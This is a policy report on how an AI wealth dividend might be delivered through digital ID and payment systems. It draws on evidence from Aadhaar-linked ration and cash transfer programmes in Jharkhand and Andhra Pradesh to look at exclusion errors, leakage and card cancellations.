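# Paying out AI wealth through digital ID and payment systems: exclusion, surveillance, control and safeguards

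## How an AI dividend would reach people, and where it can fail

An AI dividend is a regular payment to individuals, funded from the profits, shares or taxes of AI companies. The nearest working model is in Alaska, where a state fund has collected surplus oil revenue since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, as Schena explains in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026); the 2026 payment is $1,200. During 2026, AI companies and politicians proposed doing something similar with the wealth they expect AI to create. Most of the argument has been about who would give up the money, with far less about how it would reach several hundred million people, or several billion.

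Paying a dividend to everyone requires an identification system, so that the payer can tell one person from another. It also requires a payment system, made up of the accounts, networks and agents through which money reaches recipients. Many governments have already linked the two by connecting state ID numbers to bank accounts or phone wallets. A new dividend would probably use those links, since building new ones for a whole population takes years.

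### What the proposals contain on delivery

OpenAI's plan, published in April 2026, proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and would give every citizen a stake. The passage reproduced by Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* has only one clause on delivery: returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". The lack of detail is not very surprising, since the company's web page for the plan, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 projects that the company chose in August to develop the ideas, on subjects including taxes, ownership models and safety nets, but none of the summaries concerns how to identify recipients or move money to them.

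Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) on 18 June 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would take half the shares of every company with more than $200 million a year in AI-related receipts and place them in a federal fund.

Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Congress could each year appropriate 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs. The money would go to "direct payments to the American people" and to health care, education, housing and the environment, "in such manner as Congress may provide". The bill does not define recipients or specify a paying agency, form of identification or type of account. It sets detailed rules for who may sit on the seven-member commission that would manage the shares, and reserves one seat for an expert in privacy and data protection. But the commission's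 duties concern the shares, so another law would have to set out how payments are delivered. The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 overview for Congress, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, covers the bill and the companies' ideas but not delivery.

Who would be paid is still unsettled. The bill refers to both "the American people" and "every man, woman and child in the United States". The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, promises money to "everyone in America", while OpenAI wrote of citizens. A U.S. citizen living in Portugal, a permanent resident in Ohio and a student on a visa would each qualify under some of these phrases but not others.

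The choice of who counts also changes the size of each payment. The sponsor's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the fund at $7 trillion at current valuations, and 5% of that is $350 billion a year. Diamandis (2026), in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, cites census figures of 269.8 million adults and about 72 million children, or roughly 342 million people. Divided equally, $350 billion comes to about $1,020 each per year, or $85 a month. This is consistent with a report on the bill by The Center Square, a news service, which gave a figure of more than $1,000 a year. If only adults counted, each would get about $1,300 a year.

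These figures are upper limits, because they leave nothing for housing or health care. They also assume that the fund has enough cash, and the bill doesn't let it sell shares to make payments. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the senator expects the money to come from the dividends that the companies pay their shareholders, but concedes that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Since the public would own half of each company, the firms would have to pay out about $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. The early payments could easily be much smaller than $1,000. The same article describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

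The Windfall Trust is a non-profit that grew out of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced technology. On the Trust's behalf, Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* proposes a global dividend of recurring payouts to individuals, beginning with the poorest communities and spreading as the money grows. The essay is mostly about funding and legal form. The Future of Life Institute's earlier description, *The Windfall Trust*, lists "payout algorithms" among the parts researchers still had to design. Planners also know least about the payment systems available to the poorest, who would be paid first. Brookings' *Assessing infrastructure readiness for scaling digital cash transfers* notes that a lack of systematic information across countries has made it hard to judge how far digital payments could reach people in extreme poverty.

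Two announcements in October 2026 came closer to actual transfers. Anthropic committed 5% of its own shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that might make "direct distributions to specific populations" (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026), but it did not name the populations or a way of paying them. Its earlier *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) had listed national wealth funds with AI holdings among ideas worth studying, without endorsing them. Elon Musk promised every American child one share of the rocket and AI company SpaceX through Trump Accounts, which are federal investment accounts for children. In *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, Cannon (2026) argues for similar accounts for adults.

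Trump Accounts are a payment channel that already exists. Diamandis reports that automatic enrolment took in more than 60 million children on 1 October. There are 72 million Americans under 18, so up to 12 million children had no account on the first day. Some of them may be ineligible, and others may join later. Still, a gift to "every child" paid only through these accounts would miss as many as one in six.

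### Three countries with working systems

Other countries have paid people through linked IDs and accounts for years, and India, Brazil and Kenya have done so in quite different ways.

India has given more than a billion people a 12-digit Aadhaar number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Government agencies use the number to send money to bank accounts and to check who is collecting subsidised food.

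Brazil pays poor families a monthly benefit, Bolsa Família, and picks them from a national registry of low-income households. Since 2020 its central bank has run Pix, a system that moves money between any two accounts within seconds.

In 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which lets people store and send money with a basic mobile phone and withdraw cash at small shops. Opening an account normally requires a national ID card, so access to this private payment system depends on being registered with the state.

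### One payment in six steps

Suppose a retired bricklayer is due $85 a month from an AI dividend. Six things have to go right before they receive the money.

The first step is enrolment, which records a person in an ID system for the first time. An official takes the person's name and date of birth, and perhaps fingerprints and a photograph. People who have no birth certificate, or who cannot travel to the office, are left out at this step. Others are enrolled with a misspelt name or a wrong birth date, and the mistake carries over into every later step.

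The next step is deduplication, which checks each new enrolment against everyone already enrolled so that nobody registers twice. Too many people share names and birthdays for those to be enough, so large systems compare fingerprints or, in the case of the private register World ID, irises. A newcomer is more likely to be falsely matched as the register grows. If the software wrongly declares a match once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer to a register of 342 million people has about a 29% chance of being matched to a stranger. At one error per trillion, the chance is about 0.03%. Engineers can make the software require a closer match, which wrongly flags fewer honest newcomers but lets more people register twice.

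The payer must then decide who is eligible. Even a universal dividend requires someone to keep track of births, deaths and moves abroad. A dividend that starts with the poor usually also needs a social registry, a database of households used to decide who qualifies for benefits. Two kinds of error can occur here and at every other step in the payment chain. An exclusion error occurs when an entitled person does not get the payment, for example because the registry still shows a wage from a job that ended two years ago. An inclusion error occurs when someone who is not entitled gets it, as when payments continue to the account of a person who has died. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. An agency that demands fresh proof of life every three months will make fewer payments to people who have died, but it will also cut off some living recipients who missed the letter.

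Seeding links the bricklayer's ID number to a record in the benefit programme or at a bank. If a clerk mistypes a digit and the resulting number belongs to someone else, the money goes to that person's account. The error is hard to detect because the payer's ledger shows a completed payment. Only the bricklayer knows the money never arrived, and has to convince the office that its records are wrong.

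The transfer itself can fail because accounts go dormant, networks go down, or a village agent runs out of banknotes. Some money may also be lost to leakage, which is government money that never reaches the intended recipients, such as when an agent hands over $80 of an $85 payment and keeps the rest. High fees can also reduce what people receive. According to Social Income, an organisation that sends cash to people in poverty, a migrant who sends $200 home loses $14 of it, or 7%. A global dividend that paid similar charges on $350 billion a year would lose $24.5 billion of it. Governments have tried new payment systems to reach remote places. The Marshall Islands pays a basic income from a trust fund, and according to PINA, a Pacific news agency, it offers a digital token pegged to the US dollar because its people live on hundreds of remote islands.

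The last step is authentication at collection, which checks that the person present is the one on record. The bricklayer presses a finger on a scanner at a shop, but decades of handling brick and mortar can wear down the ridges so that the scanner finds no match. The scanner may also need a network connection that the shop does not have that day. If authentication fails, the bricklayer may go unpaid unless the system has an override, another way to pay an entitled person, such as a code sent by phone or a paper register that the shopkeeper signs. Authentication can also accept the wrong person, such as a relative who knows the bricklayer's PIN and can collect the money and keep it.

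Small losses add up along such a chain. If 99% of entitled people got through each step, and the losses at each step were independent, 94% would receive their money. In a country of 342 million, the remaining 6% is about 20 million people. The number excluded would probably be lower, even if 99% still got through each step, because the same people often fail at several steps. A person without papers, for example, often lacks a bank account too, and would have to fix both problems before receiving a first payment.

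### When the money arrives with terms attached

A payment can pass all six steps and still do something other than put free cash in a person's hands.

Conditionality is a rule that stops or cuts payment unless the recipient does something. Yelizarova praises a mild example from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in the United States that pays members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. The tribe holds children's shares in trust until adulthood and often requires training in personal finance before releasing them. A system that can withhold money until someone finishes a short course could also withhold it for other reasons, and those running an AI dividend would always be tempted to add more conditions.

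A restricted payment is money that works only for approved goods, sellers, places or dates. Musk's donated SpaceX shares are restricted by date. Under the account rules that Diamandis cites, they stay locked for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first. The lock keeps the child's savings from being spent early, but it also prevents a family whose income has collapsed from using the gift for rent.

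Function creep is the use of an ID or benefit database for purposes other than the one it was built for. A clear example would be an immigration service searching the dividend's address list. Milder forms can have legitimate purposes. Biometric Update's *World Bank proposes conceptual model for VC-based reusable digital payment IDs* describes a credential that would attach a state-backed identity to payments, to cut fraud and speed up the opening of accounts. Under the World Bank's design, users could also choose to share their payment history to get credit or insurance. But if lenders refused anyone who did not share, users would have little real choice, and a record built to deliver a dividend would help decide who gets a loan.

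### Why a 2% failure rate can mean two different things

Officials tend to report a payment system's performance as a single success rate, but a failure rate that sounds negligible per visit can affect many people over a year. Suppose authentication succeeds 98% of the time and each recipient collects money every month. If failures were independent, the chance of getting through twelve months without one would be 0.98^12, or about 78.5%. About 21.5% of recipients, more than one in five, would therefore have at least one failure during the year.

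Real failures are seldom independent. Worn fingerprints and poor village signals persist from month to month, and a wrong digit stays wrong until someone corrects it, so the same 2% failure rate can fall repeatedly on a small group. Among a million recipients, the overall rate could be 2% because failures are independent or, in an extreme case, because 4% of people fail half the time and everyone else never fails.

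| In one year, among a million people paid monthly | Independent failures | Failures concentrated in 4% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Failed collections | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| People with at least one failure | about 215,000 | about 40,000 |
| People with three or more failures | about 1,500 | about 39,000 |
| Average failures per affected person | 1.1 | 6 |

Clustering cuts the number of people who ever have trouble by about four-fifths, but multiplies the number in serious trouble by about 25. An official who looked only at the success rate could not tell whether failures were clustered, and a survey question about whether people had ever had a problem would wrongly make clustering look like an improvement.

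The remedy differs too. If failures are independent accidents, a second try is nearly enough, because two in a row would happen only 0.02 × 0.02 of the time, or once in 2,500 visits. Trying again helps much less when the cause is a worn fingerprint. People in the unlucky 4% need another way to prove who they are, or somebody with the authority to pay them anyway. An agency can find them only if it counts failures per person, rather than just totalling failed transactions.

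### What a missed payment costs

A payment error does less harm to a household that has other money. For now, most of the sums under discussion are small compared with a wage. The bill's $85 a month would be a supplement for most American families. According to *The Latest and Biggest Universal Basic Income News*, an advocacy newsletter, 118 million women in India receive monthly cash from their state governments, worth roughly 5–12% of household income. A family that misses one of those payments still has about nine-tenths of its usual income.

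The case for an AI dividend, though, rests largely on the possibility that wages will shrink. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in June that large and lasting job losses would probably require long-term income support "for a significant fraction of the labor force" (quoted by Roll Call). Diamandis predicts government payments of $3,000 a month to everybody, about 35 times the bill's figure. Huang and Manning add in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that living on such payments would make people dependants.

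If a household has an income of $2,000 a month, pays $900 in rent and gets 10% of its income from the dividend, a missed payment leaves it with $1,800, and it pays the rent and cuts back elsewhere. If the dividend supplies 80%, a missed payment leaves $400, which doesn't cover the rent. Economists often model well-being as the logarithm of income, which means an extra dollar matters more to someone with less money. On that model, losing 80% of a month's income is about 15 times as bad as losing 10%, although the lost sum is only eight times as large. Savings help, but a household that lives mainly on the dividend may have few. It also has less money for the bus to the office that could fix the mistake, and it is already in debt if a second payment is missed.

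An error rate that a government could tolerate in an $85 supplement might be intolerable in the same system once people lived on the payments. A global dividend that begins with the poorest communities would face this problem from the first payment, even if AI had not yet displaced any workers, because a few tens of dollars a month can be a large part of income there.

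## India's food rations: what fingerprint checks did in Jharkhand

India's Public Distribution System provides cheap or free grain to about 800 million people through more than half a million ration shops. The benefit is food rather than money, but families must go through most of the same steps to collect it as people would to collect an AI dividend. Many recipients are poor enough that missing a month's ration means eating less.

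In August 2016 the eastern state of Jharkhand began requiring fingerprint checks in its ration shops, and it let the economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar randomise which areas would start first. Their paper, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), compared the grain the government sent out with the grain families took home.

### How the shops work and how dealers steal

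A 2013 law allows up to 75% of the rural population and 50% of the urban population to receive rations. The poorest households can claim 35 kg of grain a month, according to a government reply to India's Parliament, and other eligible families can claim 5 kg per person. Each family has a ration card that lists its members. At the time of the Jharkhand reforms, cardholders paid 3 rupees a kilo for rice and 2 for wheat, 80–90% below the market price. For the average family in the trial, the discount on all rationed goods was worth 595 rupees a month, then about $9, or 14% of the poverty line for a household of that size.

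A licensed dealer runs each shop and can sell the same rice on the open market for several times the ration price. Dealers can divert grain in two main ways. In identity fraud, the dealer records a sale to someone who never got the grain, either a "ghost" who exists only on paper or a real cardholder whom the dealer turned away. In quantity fraud, which people in Jharkhand call *katauti*, a real cardholder receives 20 kg but signs for 25. A fingerprint scan can make identity fraud harder, but it does nothing to stop quantity fraud, because the real cardholder is there to be scanned.

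Theft in Jharkhand had fallen a long way before the scanners arrived. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020), three economists who have studied the state's ration shops for years, dispute many of the trial's conclusions in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, but they accept this one. In a longer critique for the website Ideas for India, Drèze and colleagues put losses at 80–85% of the grain in the early 2000s. The trial found losses of about 20% by early 2017 in areas that did not yet have scanners. The critics attribute the fall to wider coverage, computerised records, public audits and cardholders' greater awareness of what they were owed, all of which reduced theft without cutting people off from their rations.

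Fingerprint scanners were poorly suited to fixing most of the remaining 20% loss. In the areas without scanners, 15% of households got nothing in a typical month, while the other 85% received 94% of their entitlement on average. Of every 100 kg the government sent out, roughly 15 kg went missing because some households got nothing and 5 kg because others got less than their entitlement.

Grain drawn in the names of ghosts could explain only a small part of the 15 kg. Survey teams looked for the households on the official list and found 97% of them, so removing every ghost would have saved at most about 3 kg in 100. The teams also asked the real households that never collected grain why they hadn't. Only 1% said they didn't need it. The others had tried to collect it and failed, or had expected to fail.

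### Phase one: a finger on the scanner

Muralidharan and colleagues drew ten districts at random from 17 of the state's 24, leaving out seven where fingerprint checks or a related reform had already begun. They divided the ten districts' 132 sub-districts, each home to about 96,000 people, into 87 that would get fingerprint machines early and 45 that would get them later. The sample represents 15.1 million ration recipients. Interviewers followed a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries through a first survey and three more in 2017, and the researchers matched the answers to official records of grain deliveries.

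The state carried out the plan quickly. In early 2017, 91% of households in the early areas said their dealer was using the machine, compared with 6% in the late areas.

To serve a customer, the dealer typed in the ration card number, and the machine listed the family members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to that card. The dealer chose the person who was present, and that person pressed a finger on the scanner. Most shops checked the print online against the central Aadhaar database, while shops without a signal stored it and uploaded it later. After three failed scans, a customer could ask for a code by phone, but rural Jharkhand had only 40 phone connections per 100 people. If nobody in the family had a linked number, the machine listed no one to scan.

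The fingerprint checks did not measurably reduce theft. Estimated leakage rose slightly, but the rise could easily be chance, and the data make a fall of more than 1.7% of the grain's value unlikely. The government still sent every dealer the full amount of grain for every card on the list, so a failed or missing scan did not reduce the dealer's supply. Spending rose by about 2%, for reasons that had little to do with fingerprints.

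Collecting the ration became harder. In the late areas, a family spent the equivalent of Rs 41 a month on fares and lost time, and the machines added Rs 7, or 17%. Wasted trips doubled, from about one every eight months to one every four. Families also lost some freedom to send whoever could be spared from work. Under the old system, neighbours had sometimes collected for each other. The government also paid Rs 6 per card each month for the machines. The combined cost was Rs 13 a month per family, and the machines did not recover any stolen grain.

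The chance of getting no rations in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points. Muralidharan and colleagues apply this increase to the areas that had machines and estimate that nearly 300,000 people lost their rations. The result is significant only at the 10% level, which means that if the machines had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large between 5% and 10% of the time. With the usual 95% margin, the true figure could be anywhere from none to about 630,000 people.

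The evidence is much stronger for the 23% of households whose cards had no Aadhaar number linked at the start. These households were poorer and less educated than the rest. Their chance of receiving anything fell by 10 percentage points, about four times the standard error, and the average value of what they received fell by Rs 49 a month, or 12.6%. A 10-point loss among 23% of households lowers the overall average by 2.3 points, which is nearly the whole average effect. So the estimate of 300,000 is more believable than its margin of error alone would suggest.

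Weak phone signals, which many people had expected to be the main problem, made no clear difference. Most of the damage happened at the seeding step, before anyone reached the scanner. Linked households received about as much grain as before. This is an example of the clustering problem, because a loss that was small on average fell heavily on one group.

### Phase two: cutting the dealers' grain

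In July 2017 Jharkhand started using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. It calculated how much rice and wheat the dealer should have left over, and sent only enough to bring that stock up to what customers could claim. Officials called this reconciliation. It was supposed to remove the reward for identity fraud, because the state would deduct any grain that nobody had signed for from the next delivery.

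The state also applied the rule to past months. Suppose a dealer's customers are entitled to 1,000 kg a month and the dealer has been handing out 850 kg. After eight months the machine shows 1,200 kg of undistributed grain, so in July the government sends none. The dealer is meant to hand out 850 kg from stock, leaving 350 kg, and in August the government sends 650 kg to bring the total back to 1,000 kg. From September it sends 850 kg a month. Customers lose nothing if the dealer still has the 1,200 kg, but if the dealer has already sold it, the shop has no grain in July and too little in August.

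Many dealers had in fact sold it. In the first month, the value of grain sent out fell by 19% in the late areas, which had been using machines for two months, and by 37% in the early areas, which had eleven months of records. Families bore 22% of the cut in the late areas and 34% in the early ones, and dealers absorbed the rest. Over four months, families in the early areas bore an average of 49%.

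Quantity fraud continued, and some families even helped to hide it. When Muralidharan and colleagues matched survey answers to the machines' logs, they found that families had systematically signed, by fingerprint, for more grain than they received. A dealer could now truthfully tell a customer that signing for a smaller amount would mean less grain for the shop the next month.

The share of people receiving nothing rose by 13 percentage points in the early areas and 4.3 points in the late ones. That is 1.2 to 1.7 million people in July alone, depending on when seven districts that were in the sampling frame but not studied got their machines. Adding the 300,000 from phase one gives the published total of 1.5 to 2 million who lost access at some point, though this would double-count anyone who lost rations in both phases. The study represents 15.1 million recipients, so roughly one in ten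 to one in eight lost access.

Dealers and customers both complained, and the government granted exemptions. It suspended the policy in November, after four months.

### Pain without gain, or a badly managed transition?

Drèze and Khera had already surveyed 890 Jharkhand households with two colleagues in June 2017, and concluded that fingerprint checks brought "pain without gain". The trial by Muralidharan and colleagues confirmed this for phase one, as they said in their reply on Ideas for India. The two groups disagree about reconciliation. Muralidharan and colleagues think it cut theft, and that most of the harm came from a rushed start. Drèze and colleagues answer that theft dipped briefly before the policy collapsed, and that a reform which leaves over a million people without food for a month has failed.

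Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so the researchers had no area without it for comparison. They instead compared each month with the trend before July. There is still good evidence that the change was real. Supplies of rice and wheat fell abruptly in the month the policy started, while supplies of salt, sugar and kerosene, which the policy did not cover, did not fall similarly. Supplies also fell more in areas with more months of records, and the researchers had assigned those areas at random.

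The gain may not have lasted. The table's monthly figures are approximate because they follow the trend line that Muralidharan and colleagues fitted for the early areas.

| Change from earlier trend, rupees per card | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of grain sent to dealers | −182 | −118 | −54 | +10 |
| Value received by families | −62 | −49 | −36 | −23 |
| Leakage | −121 | −70 | −19 | +32 |

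By October, leakage was above its earlier trend, and families were still getting less. The researchers prefer the July figures as a guide to the long run because the state followed its own formula most closely that month. In later months, its records showed negative grain stocks for some dealers, an impossible figure that let them receive more than the rule allowed. This is a reasonable argument about what strict enforcement might do, but it also means that strict enforcement lasted for about a month.

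The critics describe the savings as "a temporary recovery of past leakages", and the figures give some support for this. When reconciliation started, the average shop in the early areas had 7,715 kg of undistributed grain on its books, or about 30 kg per family, roughly a month's supply. Deliveries then ran 17% below trend for four months, so the government held back about 68% of one month's grain. In the late areas, the recorded stock was around half a month's supply and the government held back 36% of a month's grain. In both areas, the government held back less grain than dealers were already supposed to have. Four months of data can't show whether theft would have stayed lower once that stock was gone.

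In the early areas, poor families also lost food worth 96 paise (hundredths of a rupee) for every rupee of leakage that the policy prevented over four months. On the most favourable figures, from the late areas in July, they lost 28 paise per rupee.

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that the state could have avoided this with a "clean slate", forgiving the missing stock and counting only new deliveries. Their evidence is that families lost more where dealers had more unexplained grain on their books. With 30 kg per family on the books, families lost Rs 62 in July, and with 13 kg they lost Rs 20. A straight line through those two points gives a rough estimate of a Rs 12 gain if the books had started at zero. The published estimate, which uses all the data, is a gain of Rs 7, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a 77% cut in leakage.

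Drèze and colleagues call this very speculative. That seems a little harsh, since the difference between the two groups comes from random assignment and points clearly to the old stocks as a cause of harm. But the estimate for zero stock is fragile, because the Rs 20 loss has a standard error of about Rs 8. If the true loss were Rs 28, the same calculation would give a small loss at zero stock instead of a gain. The method also assumes that eleven months with the machines affected losses only through the stock on the books. Dealers might have used the extra time to learn tricks such as taking fingerprints one day and promising the grain for another.

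A clean slate would also not have helped households with no linked number, which had lost rations months before reconciliation began. They needed more time to link their cards or some other way to collect food. The same three economists had earlier found in Andhra Pradesh that biometric payments could cut theft without harming recipients, under a slower rollout with manual fallbacks. They attributed the difference to political aims, because the main aim in Jharkhand was to save money.

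The critics agree that aims matter but draw the opposite lesson. They write that an adviser to the government can recommend trying again with more care, but someone advising the cardholders would have to ask whether the same government is likely to take that care. The critics have the stronger argument about the events of 2017. The researchers who ran the trial explain plausibly how to do better, and Jharkhand did bring reconciliation back in August 2018, but the study had ended by then.

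Both sides also agree that reconciliation can be done without checking fingerprints online. It requires reliable records of who received what, which a simpler card could produce. Neither fingerprint checks nor a card would catch a dealer who hands over 20 kg and records 25.

### Cancelled cards and reported starvation deaths

A family that failed a scan could try again the following month, but a family whose ration card the state had cancelled could not. On 27 March 2017, Jharkhand's most senior civil servant announced that every card not linked to Aadhaar would become void nine days later, on 5 April, and that the state had already declared nearly 300,000 cards invalid. At other times that year, the state gave totals as high as 1.16 million. In September it listed the cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its achievements.

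The trial's household visits made it possible to check that description. In the ten study districts, the state deleted 144,161 cards between October 2016 and May 2018, about 6% of the total and three times the earlier rate. It deleted 36% of unlinked cards but only 2% of linked ones. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that of the 213 households in the survey sample whose cards were deleted, 26 were fake and 187 (88%) were real.

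This is mostly because ghosts were so rare. An unlinked card was more likely than a linked one to belong to a ghost, but ghosts made up at most 3% of the whole list, so the vast majority of unlinked cards still belonged to real people who hadn't completed the paperwork.

Some of the 187 households, though real, may have become too well off to qualify. Drèze and colleagues think this was a small minority, because most rural households in Jharkhand qualify and the state chose which cards to cancel by their missing Aadhaar links, not by income. They add that officials did not tell the families that their cards had been cancelled, or why.

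Santoshi Kumari, aged 11, died in Jharkhand's Simdega district on 28 September 2017, six days after the state advertised its ration card cancellations. Activists and neighbours said that her family had been without rations because its card was not linked to Aadhaar, and that she had asked for rice before she died. The government blamed malaria, but the state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the family's card because it was not linked.

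The Wire describes Santoshi Kumari's death as the first in a series of alleged starvation deaths in the state. Such cases are hard to settle, partly because hunger and disease can both contribute to a death: a badly nourished child is more likely to die of an infection such as malaria. The reports can't establish how many people died because of cancelled cards. In her case, though, the cancellation and the reason for it are not in dispute, and her family was so poor that it had little to fall back on.

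In February 2019, despite the controversy, Jharkhand again made it mandatory to link ration cards to Aadhaar. India's Supreme Court had ruled a few months earlier that governments could require Aadhaar for welfare.

### Nearly complete linkage, and 15.8 million disabled cards

By July 2026, official figures showed almost all ration cards linked to Aadhaar. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* says a parliamentary committee counted 205 million ration cards covering about 800 million people, with Aadhaar numbers linked to 99.8% of cards and 99.3% of beneficiaries. A government statement that month, reported in Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*, gave nearly the same figures and added that 99.8% of shops had the electronic machines. Unlinked cards, which did most of the harm in Jharkhand's first phase, should therefore be a much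 smaller problem now, although the 0.7% of beneficiaries without a linked Aadhaar number still amount to about 5.6 million people.

The linkage rate is also a poor measure of who gets fed, because a state can raise it either by linking more cards or by deleting unlinked ones. In a village with 100 cards, 90 of them linked, officials could help five more families link their cards and delete the other five. The village would then have 100% linkage, but only 95 cards. Jharkhand's rate rose above 99% by May 2018 while the state was deleting more than a third of its unlinked cards.

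Nationally, the committee counted 68 million cards removed between 2013 and 2025, and presented the removals as better targeting. Nearly 25 million of these cards were cancelled between 2020 and October 2025, with the most in 2022, according to The Wire's *Nearly 2.5 Crore Ration Cards Cancelled in Last 5 Years* (2025). Deletions have been fairly steady since then, at 4.2 million in 2023, 4.9 million in 2024 and 4.1 million in 2025, according to The Pioneer's *41.41 lakh fake ration cards deleted in 2025*.

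Officials have often described these totals in terms of fraud. The consumer affairs minister told parliament in December 2025 that states had removed more than 20 million "ineligible and bogus" cards and were responsible for deletions (News On AIR, *Over Two Crore Bogus Ration Cards Removed*, 2025). But another reply that month also gave reasons for deletion that need not involve fraud. Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* lists deaths, permanent moves and mismatched records alongside duplicates and ineligibility.

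According to the same reply, the central government had received no complaints of wrongful deletion, but this is weak evidence that no cards were wrongly deleted. Jharkhand's families did not know why they had lost their cards, and a family that did know would probably complain to the dealer or a local office, not to a ministry in Delhi. Jharkhand's 88% can't be applied to the whole country, since other states used different rules and had different numbers of ghosts. Only visits to the affected households could show how many were real.

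India has good reason to clean up the list. It still bases the size of the scheme on its 2011 census, so places are limited, and removing a dead person's entry could free a place for someone who is waiting. The harder problem is finding the outdated entries without making everyone else verify theirs again.

India's current answer is e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), in which each person on a ration card verifies their identity against Aadhaar. It is meant to show that the person is still there, whereas a linked Aadhaar number shows only that somebody once entered it. Recipients have to do the work. The Wire's *Mandatory E-KYC Drive Sparks Panic Among Ration Card Holders, Activists Demand Halt* reports that migrant workers spent thousands of rupees to hurry back to their villages because they feared losing their cards. In 2025 the state of Odisha planned to stop rice rations for 2.06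 million people who had missed the e-KYC deadline. The state's minister said in The Week's *Odisha to suspend ration cards of 20.58 lakh people* (2025) that this would make genuine beneficiaries come to the shops, where staff could verify them.

The central government has since extended that approach to unused cards. Under an order described by The Tribune, states must temporarily disable the card of anyone who has not collected rations for six months. They then have three months to visit the household and complete e-KYC. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reported on 29 September that the plan covers 15.8 million cards. That is about one in 13 of the 205.8 million cards active in July, a total given in Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Has 16.58 Lakh Active Ration Cards*, and more than three times as many as states deleted in any of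 the previous three years.

Some of these cardholders surely don't want the grain. Kerala Kaumudi's *17.85 lakh ration cardholders in Kerala may stop receiving food grains* (2026) reports that the government is looking for people who keep a ration card mainly to qualify for other benefits, such as public health insurance. The order is milder than Jharkhand's nine-day ultimatum because it starts with a freeze and requires officials to visit. Migrants can now collect rations in any state, which removes one innocent reason for leaving a card unused.

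But in Jharkhand's survey, almost every household that never collected grain did want it, so an unused card is not good evidence that its rations are unwanted. A person whose fingerprints repeatedly fail, or who has given up on a dishonest dealer, can look the same in the records as a ghost. The freeze then formally cuts them off, and they have to pass another identity check to get rations again. National statistics would not reveal this problem. The Pioneer reports that 98.75% of grain distribution uses digital authentication, but that percentage counts only grain that people received, so it leaves out anyone who went home with nothing.

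Jharkhand was acting on the same six-month test before October. Punjabi Jagran's *ਰਾਸ਼ਨ ਕਾਰਡ ਧਾਰਕ ਸਾਵਧਾਨ* (2026) reported in August that officials were removing names and preparing action against 163,000 beneficiaries who had not collected their grain. In Kerala the freeze took effect on 1 October, and cards could be cancelled permanently if their holders missed the e-KYC deadline. The state asked for more time on 23 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC* (2026). The first three months of the freeze end at the end of December.

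## India's cash transfers: lower theft, misdirected money and wrong records

The best evidence that fingerprint checks can help recipients comes from Andhra Pradesh, a southern state that used them when paying wages and pensions several years before Jharkhand put scanners in its ration shops. Theft fell sharply, and researchers found no sign that poor households lost access to their money. India's later national transfers had more mixed results. Some payments went to accounts that people didn't know they had, and some families lost benefits because of someone else's records.

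### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The state used the checks in two programmes. A national work scheme offers each rural household 100 days of paid work a year, and a pension scheme makes monthly payments to poor people who are elderly, widowed or disabled. The work scheme was easier to steal from because the local official who reported each person's days of work often handled the wages too. The official could report ten days for someone who had worked six and keep the extra pay.

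People gave ten fingerprints and a photograph to get a smartcard linked to a new bank account. Banks hired an agent in each village to check the holder's fingerprint against the card and hand over the cash. The check worked offline. The official who recorded the days people worked no longer handled the money.

*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) tested the cards across 157 sub-districts with 19 million people. A lottery decided which areas got the cards first and which got them two years later. The comparison excluded areas that got them in between, so that the state could keep expanding the rollout during the trial. The researchers conducted nearly 16,000 household interviews and matched the answers to the state's payment records.

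*Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) reports that the wait between doing the work and collecting the wages fell by 29% and became more predictable. J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, puts the reduction at six to ten days in its summary, *Improving Governance Through Biometric Authentication and Secure Payments in India*.

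| | Areas without smartcards | Change in areas with smartcards |
|---|---|---|
| Work-scheme wages lost to leakage | 30.8% | down 12.7 percentage points |
| Pension money lost to leakage | 6% | down 2.9 points |
| Time spent collecting wages | 112 minutes | down 22 minutes |
| Households taking part in the work scheme | 42% | up 7 points |

Leakage fell by about two-fifths for wages and about half for pensions, and the money went to recipients instead. Government spending didn't change, while workers' weekly earnings from the scheme rose by 24%. These figures are averages for everyone in the areas that got the new system early. Only about half of payments there went through it after two years, so the effect on people who used a card was probably larger. When asked, 90% of workers and 93% of pensioners said they preferred the new system.

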